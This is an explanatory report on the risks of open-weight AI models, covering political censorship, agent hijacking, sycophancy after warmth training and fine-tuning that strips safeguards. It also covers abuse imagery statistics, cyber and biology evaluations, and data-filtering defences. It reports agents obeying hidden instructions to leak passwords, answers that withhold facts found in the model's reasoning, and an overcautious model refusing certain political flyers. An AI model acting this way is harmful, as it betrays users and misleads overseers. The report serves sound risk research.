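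CAISI is hardly neutral, since the commerce secretary presented its results as proof that "American AI dominates". Independent studies confirm the slant but differ on its size. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) classified 6.83 per cent of R1's answers in Simplified Chinese as propaganda, against 4.83 per cent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, and found almost none from either model in English. Results depend heavily on which questions are used. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that o3-mini-high also censored about 83 per cent of an existing set of China-related prompts, because many asked for something harmful.

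The slant can also affect answers to questions that have nothing to do with China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. On the ten worst-affected topics, material about China displaced much of the response in 24 per cent of English answers and 59 per cent of Mandarin ones. Kimi K2.5's rate rose from 41 per cent in English to 83 per cent in Mandarin, while Qwen 3.5's was roughly 14 per cent in both. Asked about the national cuisine of Taiwan, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. The percentages are approximate because Claude did the scoring, each model answered each question once, and the hosts on OpenRouter may have added instructions.

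Refusals trained into a model have little effect on most apps. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) counted 18 refusals in 23,736 attempts by Chinese models to answer questions about company reports, mostly because the text mentioned a Chinese leader. Refusals would be a much bigger problem for a news or homework app in Mandarin.

### In the weights or in a filter

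An app maker that runs a model on its own machines avoids any filter on the training company's own service, but it keeps any behavior trained into the weights. Naseh and colleagues ran R1 locally and still collected about 10,030 prompts that it censored and three other models did not. In the financial study, Kimi K2.6 refused nothing when accessed through an outside provider, but a filter on Moonshot's own service might have blocked some of the same questions.

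Counting a model's refusals measures only part of its slant. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers and found that sensitive facts often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answers. An app that shows only the final answer gives the user no sign that anything is missing.

Censorship can carry over to an American model when a Chinese company fine-tunes it. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B discussed Taiwan, protests and human rights in China, while the version DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers refused all three. Naseh and colleagues found only limited censorship in the distilled models they tested, so how much carries over probably depends on the model and the questions.

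### Training the slant out

In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to answer questions that the original censored. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1* reports that the company identified about 300 censored topics and gathered 40,000 prompts in several languages, but did not say exactly where it got the factual answers. Perplexity then tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, and its *R1 1776* describes the model as "fully 'uncensored'".

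A developer called xlr8harder gave several models 50 politically sensitive requests. R1 1776 refused many of those written in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*.

Rager and colleagues tested the smaller, 70-billion-parameter version. They wrote the first words of the model's reasoning so that it would continue with a list of subjects it should avoid, then checked separately which of those it refused. An 8-bit copy refused ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese government, while the full-precision model refused none of them. Perplexity had been running the 8-bit copy in its paid service but had not used that copy in its own tests. The company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

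Rounding may explain this. If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.23 to 0.24 and the compressed file stores weights in steps of 0.1, both values round to 0.2 and the change is lost. The steps in an 8-bit file are much finer, but fine-tuning often moves weights by very little.

### American and European models

Each company's choices affect how its model describes the world. For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. They found differences between models from different regions, and American models also varied in how far they favoured progressive values. For *The political preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chat models standard political questionnaires, and most came out left of centre.

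American models can also apply other countries' speech restrictions. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test that Meta's Oversight Board ran from Australia, where no such restrictions apply. Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer criticising Donald Trump or King Charles, but refused all five about Xi Jinping and all five about the king of Thailand. A Thai exile using an app built on Llama 4 could get the same refusals without knowing that Meta made the model.

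Chinese state media have influenced American models as well. Osmonbekov also reports on a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked Claude Opus the same political questions in both languages. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2 per cent of the time. Nobody has shown that Anthropic intended this. A likely cause is that some of the Chinese training text comes from state media, and a small amount can have a large effect. After the researchers trained Llama 2 13B on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80 per cent of the time. Chinese companies train on similar text and also have to satisfy a regulator, so their models usually have a stronger slant.

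European sponsors have made different choices. When Mistral AI released its first chat model in September 2023, it warned that the model had no moderation mechanisms, which left app makers to add any safeguards. The universities behind Apertus wrote a charter based on Swiss values, such as neutrality and consensus, and used it in training. Users in other countries, such as Brazil, might reasonably object to either approach.

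### Security weaknesses

A growing number of apps let a model read email or web pages and act on them. In an attack called agent hijacking, someone hides instructions in that material so that, for example, a model asked to summarise an inbox sends the owner's passwords to a stranger. When CAISI simulated such attacks in 2025, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as agents running on leading American models. Ticong reports that DeepSeek agents followed instructions to steal login codes 37 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the American ones.

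The weakness varies among Chinese and open-weight models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to devise attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and the closed ones with their owners' filters on. An app maker would receive the models in much the same state, so the comparison is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the weights.

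Political training may also affect the code a model writes. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time, according to a summary by CEIAS. Mentioning that the code was for use in Tibet, for example, raised the risk of severe flaws by up to half, or to about 28 per cent if the same baseline applies. This could be an unintended effect of training rather than sabotage.

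An app maker can limit the damage from hidden instructions, regardless of which model it uses. If a shopping assistant can't send email or spend money without the user's approval, a hidden instruction to do either is much less harmful.

### Missing languages and old facts

The company that trains a model also decides which languages it processes efficiently. If the token vocabulary covers Burmese poorly, a Burmese sentence might take five times as many tokens as its English translation. At a fixed price per token, a reply in Burmese would then cost five times as much and take about five times as long to generate. Fine-tuning with LoRA doesn't solve this, because the adapter works with the vocabulary the model already has.

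A model also has no information from after its training data ends. Llama 4's data ends in August 2024, so an app that still uses it lacks later drug warnings and changes in tax law unless the app's developer supplies them, usually through a search tool. Users may not notice, since the model can state an outdated fact as confidently as a current one.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens caution

The makers of the dinner app fine-tuned Qwen on 5,000 requests, each answered with a recipe. Suppose a user with an eating disorder asks for meals that add up to 300 calories a day. The original model might have expressed concern, but the fine-tuning rewarded the model for giving recipes and not for staying careful.

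Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. After they trained Llama 2's chat model on a popular set of harmless instructions and answers, the share of harmful test requests it complied with rose from almost none to about one in six. The closed GPT-3.5 Turbo also complied with more harmful requests after they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's paid service. Adding examples of good refusals to the training data helped but did not fully restore the original behaviour.

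An app maker who trains a model further can damage more than its refusals. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained four open-weight models and GPT-4o to sound warmer, as the maker of a companion app might. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, January 2026) found that training a model to write insecure code could lead it to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. The effect was stronger in GPT-4o than in an open Qwen model. A dinner app wouldn't train on insecure code, but the result suggests that bad training examples on one subject can lead to harmful answers on others.

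The makers of the dinner app should therefore test more than the model's recipes. They could ask it a few hundred questions about self-harm, medicines and extreme diets before and after fine-tuning, which would cost very little and reveal any large change.

### Who fixes a fault, and when

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and users didn't have to do anything. The maker of an open-weight model can't withdraw a flawed version from other people's machines, as *Security Stress Test* points out in its account of weaknesses in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

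DeepSeek can publish a better version, but each app maker then has to learn of it, download it, train a new adapter, compress the result and repeat the tests. A small company may put this off for months, or may have closed while its app is still on people's phones. Apps that rent the model from a host can be easier to fix. When Perplexity fixed R1 1776 on its paid service, customers got the improvement automatically, but anyone who had made their own 8-bit copy did not.

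Updates can also take away something users value. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and many people who had grown attached to the older model protested. OpenAI brought it back for paying customers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Someone with a downloaded model can keep it as long as they have a machine to run it. People who use an open-weight model through somebody else's app don't have that protection, because the app maker can replace the model just as suddenly.

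### What companion apps and toys have to add

A model receives only text, so it can't reliably tell a 13-year-old from an adult. The app maker has to check ages, decide what happens in a crisis and filter the model's inputs and outputs. Companies that rent closed models need to do much of this too, although the model's owner usually supplies some filtering and watches for abuse. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that organisations running GLM-5.2 themselves must also provide access controls, logging and monitoring.

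The app's response to a flagged message is as important as the filter that flags it. Suppose a companion app handles 100,000 messages a day, 50 of which express suicidal thoughts. A filter that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag 45 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. If the app responds by dropping the role-play and offering a local helpline, the false alarms do little harm. If it locks the account, it cuts off about 1,000 people a day for no reason, along with 45 who may badly need someone to talk to. The filter also misses five of the suicidal messages, so the model still has to respond sensibly to those.

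Serious failures have occurred with both kinds of model:

- **Kumma (closed).** In November 2025 the US consumer group PIRG reported on a talking teddy bear from the company FoloToy, which ran on GPT-4o. It told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual fetishes, and its safeguards weakened as conversations went on. OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access.
- **Character.AI (closed).** The company ran its own unreleased models when the first families sued it over harm to teenagers, including a 14-year-old's suicide. In November 2025 it stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats.
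- **Meta's AI characters (open).** These ran on Llama in August 2025, when Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta removed the passage, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters.
- **Miiloo (model unknown).** In December 2025 NBC News tested this Chinese-made toy for young children and found that it insisted Taiwan was part of China.

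These four cases can't show which kind of model is safer, because journalists and campaigners looked into these products when something seemed wrong. Meta's failure came from its own rules, and a closed model under the same rules might have behaved just as badly. OpenAI's action against FoloToy does show one way closed models can protect children, since Alibaba could not have switched off the bear if it had run on a downloaded copy of Qwen.

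### When many apps share one base

Suppose the man with a cold doubts his chat app's advice about ibuprofen and asks a second app, and that each app gets such questions wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 0.25 per cent of the time. But if both run on Qwen, and the second is wrong in 80 per cent of the cases where the first is, both will be wrong 4 per cent of the time, sixteen times as often. The second opinion is worth much less than he thinks, and he has no way of knowing that the apps share a model.

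Using different base models reduces shared errors less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the most accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies, perhaps because they had learned from much the same text.

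Qwen has more than 170,000 published derivatives, so a flaw in one of its base models could affect a very large number of products, and an attack that works on one may work on many. A popular closed model creates the same risk for every app that rents it, though its owner can fix the flaw for all of them at once. Open weights at least let outsiders search the model for faults and give app makers more base models to choose from. Someone with a question about ibuprofen would do better to read the leaflet in the packet than to ask another app, which may share the same base model.

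## What dangers follow when capable weights cannot be recalled?

The owner of a closed model can monitor requests, ban people who misuse the model, or withdraw it. A company that publishes weights can do none of these things with copies that others run on their own machines, even if the model later proves more dangerous than tests suggested.

### What control remains after a release

Some control remains after weights are released. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company that hosts models for others knows which ones it runs, so it may be able to help the sponsor watch for misuse. A host can also ban a customer, and a hub can delete a file, but none of this affects someone who already has a copy. Meta meant the first LLaMA weights only for approved researchers, but after they leaked in March 2023, people shared them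 on file-sharing networks. People who have the weights can also often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models.

Small models are the hardest to control after release. An image generator can run on a laptop or a phone, where nobody else sees what the user makes. Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, so most people use it through a hosting company that could notice misuse. But a criminal with enough money can run it on servers rented from a cloud company, which usually doesn't look at what its customers run.

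### Marginal risk in six steps

A crime committed with an open-weight model doesn't prove that the release did harm, because the criminal might have managed just as well with a search engine or a closed chatbot. Kapoor and colleagues therefore try to isolate the marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. Their method has six steps, illustrated here with invented figures for scam emails that seem to come from a bank.

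1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it is small gangs with little technical skill.
2. Estimate the existing risk. Before the release, the gangs trick 130 people a month, 30 of them with the help of closed chatbots.
3. List the existing defences. Email filters catch most of the messages, and banks delay unusual payments.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. After the release, the number of victims rises to 135, so the release has added five. Someone who compared 135 with the 100 victims there were before chatbots existed would blame the release for 35.
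5. Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk. If email companies use the same model to build a better filter, the number might fall to 125, which is lower than before the release.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The figure of five depends on a guess about how many gangs would have got round the closed chatbots' safeguards anyway.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of the dangers of open models against these steps and found that six were incomplete. Those six could still be right, but on their own they didn't show that open models had made anything worse. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh the harm of a release against its benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

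### Sexual images of real people and children

Kapoor and colleagues found that open-weight models add considerable marginal risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent. The makers are mostly individuals and online groups, and the victims include classmates and acquaintances as well as celebrities. The abuse is older than open-weight models. People used Photoshop for it, and by 2020 a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used earlier AI techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

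Open weights let people adapt a good image generator to depict one particular person and share the result. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 public model variants made to depict identifiable people. Nearly all were on Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models, and people had downloaded the variants about 15 million times since November 2022. The subjects ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. In a closer study of about 2,000 variants, 96 per cent depicted women.

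Hawkins and colleagues relied on tags, names and descriptions and generated no images, so some of these variants may have produced only harmless pictures. But the descriptions of many pointed to sexual use, which the sites' rules forbade. The count also leaves out variants that people share privately. Making and sharing such a variant requires the base model's weights, so this part of the harm comes directly from open releases.

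The best figures on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery of children come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to view child sexual abuse material so that it can work to remove it. *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the IWF found 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The IWF put 65 per cent of the AI videos in its most extreme category, compared with 43 per cent of the other criminal videos it saw that year. Where it recorded the child's sex, 97 per cent of the AI images showed girls.

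In the newest figures, the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The headline 40 per cent compares six months with twelve, so the monthly rate was 2.8 times as high as in 2025.

These counts cover only what the IWF's analysts find, and they can change for reasons other than the amount of abuse. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) puts the 2025 total 14 per cent above 2024's. Since nearly all the videos were new, the number of still images must have fallen by about a third in 2025 before it jumped in 2026. The long-term trend is still clearly upward, and children's own reports are increasing too. A British helpline lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves, and in the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed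 that at least some of the imagery was fake. The IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 397 such reports in all of 2025. These figures include images altered with ordinary editing software.

The IWF doesn't divide its totals between open and closed models, so nobody can calculate how much of the increase comes from open weights. Its analysts, who read offenders' forums, describe open models as the offenders' "tool of choice". Forum members warn each other against cloud services because the companies might trace them, and some forums ban anyone who uses one. On one forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 models for making child sexual abuse material, some of which reproduced the faces of known victims. One woman, whom the IWF calls Olivia, was abused between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders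 can download free models trained on the pictures of her.

Kapoor and colleagues think it is too late to stop the spread of general image generators, because so many people have them and they run on ordinary devices. It is more realistic to target variants made for abuse and the images they produce. A new generator can still make abuse worse if it produces more convincing images or runs on cheaper machines. Hawkins and colleagues found that the number of variants grew faster after Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, although people had already been adapting Stable Diffusion for two years.

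### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, most of the evidence comes from tests. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger of the two models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on further training but couldn't build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks, and didn't release them.

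They compared these copies with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" danger threshold if it could give a beginner meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below this threshold.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one test and below it on the rest. On four tests run with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It did well on written questions but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

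OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model didn't reach High (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). On most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the release would add at most a small amount of biological risk.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but the comparison was stricter than it had to be. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But their training data was limited, and an attacker might find better methods later. This matters more for open weights than for a closed model, because people can keep improving a released copy for years after the safety tests end.

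A company that looks only at marginal risk can also miss a gradual rise in danger. If twenty releases in a row each add five fraud victims a month, together they add 100 a month, even though each model was only slightly more dangerous than the last. The company could justify almost any release by pointing to the previous one. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual rise and recommend that companies also consider absolute risk, which is a model's total danger regardless of how many similar models already exist.

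### Cyberattack tests in 2026

Government testers have since examined much stronger open-weight models. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on 285 difficult security puzzles, in which a model has to break into a program to find hidden text. In July, CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3 and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked it to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. They also asked it to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks.

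| Open-weight model | Test | Result | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Security puzzles solved | 32% (partly estimated) | Claude Opus 4.6: 46%; GPT-5.5: 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Best: step 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Average progress through the same attack | Step 17 | Best: step 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Browser flaws that gave it full control | 0 of 41 | Best: 20 of 41 on average |

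Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If Kimi's true success rate were one in ten, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. The simulated network had no defenders, its designers had made sure it could be breached, and Kimi started with access to it. On a real network, a failed attempt might raise an alarm and end the attack.

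Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers get much less help from those models than the table suggests.

Irregular, a security testing company, reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 was far more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models the company had tested before, but solved none of the challenges in the hardest set. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. For example, a model trained on a closed model's answers might learn little about tasks the closed model refuses.

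OpenAI had used different simulated networks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but gpt-oss's poor performance in 2025 is weak evidence of what the open-weight models of 2026 can do. Also out of date is the 2024 judgement by Kapoor and colleagues that open models added little to the danger of automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no case in which criminals had used an open model successfully for this, and they assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers.

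At least one documented attack has involved an open-weight model. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that prompted a hosted Qwen model for commands to run on infected computers. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to the Russian hacking group APT28. The attackers could have written those commands themselves, so Qwen probably gave them little extra ability. They also relied on a host, which could have cut off their access.

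### What a lag of a few months gives defenders

If open-weight models trail closed ones, defenders can use the closed models to find and repair weaknesses before everyone has a model that can exploit them. UK AISI estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best closed models on short security tasks and nearly seven months behind on long attacks. Most earlier open models it tested in 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

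CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models, but that figure covers software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning as well as security. On UK AISI's short security tasks, the same model lagged by five months. CAISI's ability scores show the size of the eight-month gap. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek would succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

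Suppose a closed model can find serious flaws in a hospital's old booking system, and the hospital needs nine months to replace it. The hospital will be ready if an equally capable open-weight model arrives ten months later, but if one arrives after five, the hospital will be exposed for four months to anyone who can run the model. The lag between the closed and open models helps only if the hospital looks for the flaws and finds them.

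In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured. If open-weight models remained four to seven months behind closed ones, one would match them between August and November. Kimi K3 clearly hadn't done so in July, and UK AISI cautioned that its earlier results couldn't predict whether open models would repeat this jump. Running the same tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in November, would help settle whether they had.

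In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026) expects the balance between attack and defence to change as the gap narrows. Clark helped found Anthropic, which sells closed models and gains if people distrust open ones. But he also argues that open models cope less well with unfamiliar problems and so can look stronger than they are, which would give defenders more time than ordinary test scores suggest.

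### The weaker evidence on biological weapons

Two studies from early 2024, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, found that language models gave people little more help in planning a biological attack than the internet did. Information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. These are good reasons to doubt the more alarming claims about models of that time, but models have improved a great deal since.

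OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss doesn't apply to newer open-weight models either. In August 2025 OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology as a precaution, without firm proof that it could help a beginner cause serious harm. CAISI later found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5 overall. DeepSeek scored 74 per cent on difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6. An open-weight model may therefore have reached the level at which OpenAI adds extra safeguards to its own products. The government evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 included no tests on biological weapons, so they can't show whether it has.

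Any estimate of the danger is a forecast. If a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by one in ten million, the expected harm is one death every ten years. If it raises the chance by one in a thousand, the expected harm is 1,000 deaths a year. We can't learn from a multiple-choice test which figure is closer to the truth. Experiments in which beginners do harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help would be better evidence, though they wouldn't show what a trained biologist could do with the model.

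A company that releases a model's weights has to judge the risk correctly beforehand, because it can't withdraw the model later as the owner of a closed model can. That is the best argument for waiting when a model has new and poorly understood abilities, even if the chance of disaster seems small.

### The safety case for releasing weights

Defenders can use the same models as attackers. A bank that has to keep its code private can still use an open-weight model to search it for flaws. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than outsiders do. Kapoor and colleagues report that language models had already improved a popular tool that finds software errors automatically.

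Attackers need only one weakness, though, while defenders have to find and repair them all. Defenders can also often use stronger closed models, so the benefit of a release to them, like the harm, should be judged by what it adds to the tools already available. That benefit is probably largest for organisations that have private data or little money. UK AISI's runs of the simulated network attack cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The lower price helps criminals as much as it helps small security teams that want to check their systems often.

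The benefits to researchers are easier to demonstrate. They can examine a model's internal calculations, and they can repeat an experiment years later because nobody can retire their copy. Some of UK AISI's own safety research depends on open weights. But much of this work needs only a moderately capable model, so it doesn't justify publishing the most dangerous ones.

Supporters of open release also point out that people misuse closed models. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. In January 2026 regulators in several countries investigated xAI after people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Monitoring can't catch all misuse, since a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief. But Anthropic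 could ban the attackers and warn their targets, and xAI could restrict Grok for everyone at once. Offenders on the forums that the IWF watches avoid monitored services, evidently because they believe that monitoring works.

Closed weights can also leak. Someone stole an image model from NovelAI in 2022, and hobbyists built many others from it. In January 2024, Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a model Mistral had shared privately. Leaked weights are as hard to recall as published ones. These cases show that keeping weights closed gives only partial protection, but most closed models have not leaked, and a thief who wants to keep using a stolen model has a reason not to share it.

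The remaining argument is that if everyone relies on a few closed models, the companies that own them decide what those models will discuss and who may use them. A government could also pressure those few companies to censor answers or report their users. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights let more people make these decisions, and Zuckerberg, in his August essay, treats concentrated power as the greater danger. Good evidence supports part of this argument. Companies already refuse service to whole countries and retire models against their users' wishes, and open weights offer a way round both. The claim that closed AI would let a company or government seize lasting political control is a forecast, as is the claim that open weights will lead to a biological attack.

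Open weights also spread power less evenly than they seem to. A government with a large data centre can run thousands of copies of Kimi K3, while a citizen struggles to run one, and no company could stop that government from using them to monitor its critics. An open-weight model several months behind the frontier is enough to keep one company from deciding what every chatbot may say, but it would do much less to restrain a company or government with a far stronger model of its own.

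## What can sponsors, hubs and hosts do to reduce the danger?

Sponsors have the best chance of reducing these dangers before release, when they can leave dangerous material out of the training data, try to make safeguards harder to remove, or withhold the weights. After release, hubs, hosts and app stores can make a harmful model harder to find or use.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

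Training a model to refuse a question usually leaves the answer in its weights, and further training can bring it out again. Further training can recover much less from a model that never read the answer. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Some models got all of the text, while others got a version without the documents related to biological weapons.

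They first had Llama 3.3 70B list key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. A simple program then searched the training data and cleared every document that contained fewer than two of the terms, about 92 per cent of the total. A small classifier sorted the rest into dangerous documents and harmless ones that used the same words. The classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

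In the two main versions, the researchers removed every document the word search flagged in the first 500 billion tokens, which was 8.4 per cent of documents. They varied the method only for the last 50 billion tokens. The word search alone removed 9.4 per cent of documents from that portion. Adding the classifier reduced this to 5 per cent, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

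The researchers tested the models with questions on subjects such as virology and laboratory methods, which stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also added a harder test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

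O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples), more than ten times as much training as safeguards added to finished models could withstand. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless Wikipedia articles.

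The longest attack took 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost about $100 at $3 per processor-hour. An attacker with the right text could easily afford a longer one. Finding that text may be harder than paying for the computing, but nobody has shown how much harder.

Filtering also fails when a user supplies the missing material. The filtered models did well when given a question and the summary of a paper that answered it. Circuit breaking prevented this, but every defence failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text. They point out that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model. That is reassuring about single facts, but less so about a model that could search hundreds of papers and explain them to a beginner.

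Later studies suggest that filtering works beyond these models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) tested it on models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at viral proteins without reducing their performance elsewhere. The effect was stronger in the larger models, which is encouraging because a larger model might have been better at inferring the missing information.

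Filters could also preserve more harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents can discard too much. A filter that works on individual tokens could remove two sentences from a textbook and keep the rest.

Filtering doesn't suit every danger, however. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that it works best for whole areas of scientific knowledge. It gives less lasting protection against toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can pick up from very little training. The filtering OpenAI used for gpt-oss appears to have had little effect, though companies publish too few details to show why. Hacking is an especially difficult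 case because a model that knows nothing about software flaws can't help a bank find the flaws in its own systems.

An image generator trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two, even if its training data contained no illegal pictures. The child-safety organisation Thorn therefore advises developers to keep the two kinds of material apart. Stability AI removed most adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, but many hobbyists disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5, which they already had. The company loosened the filter two weeks later.

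### Making safeguards harder to undo

Researchers have tried many ways to train a finished model to resist later tampering. Some repeatedly fine-tune the model on harmful examples, as an attacker would, and adjust it so that this fine-tuning works less well. Others use unlearning, which tries to erase the dangerous knowledge from the model.

These methods have a poor record. Their inventors often report that the methods withstand thousands of harmful examples, but Casper and colleagues know of none that has survived more than several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked it. If each step costs about what it did in *Deep Ignorance*, 300 steps would cost $3. Methods that resist attack for longer tend to make the model less fluent or less knowledgeable in general. Thousands of text models with their safeguards already removed are available to download, so most people wouldn't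 have to pay for the training.

Teaching a model false information about dangerous subjects hasn't worked well either. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude insert errors into biology papers, then trained filtered models on the altered papers. The models often did better on the dangerous-knowledge test afterwards, perhaps because the false papers still taught them the vocabulary.

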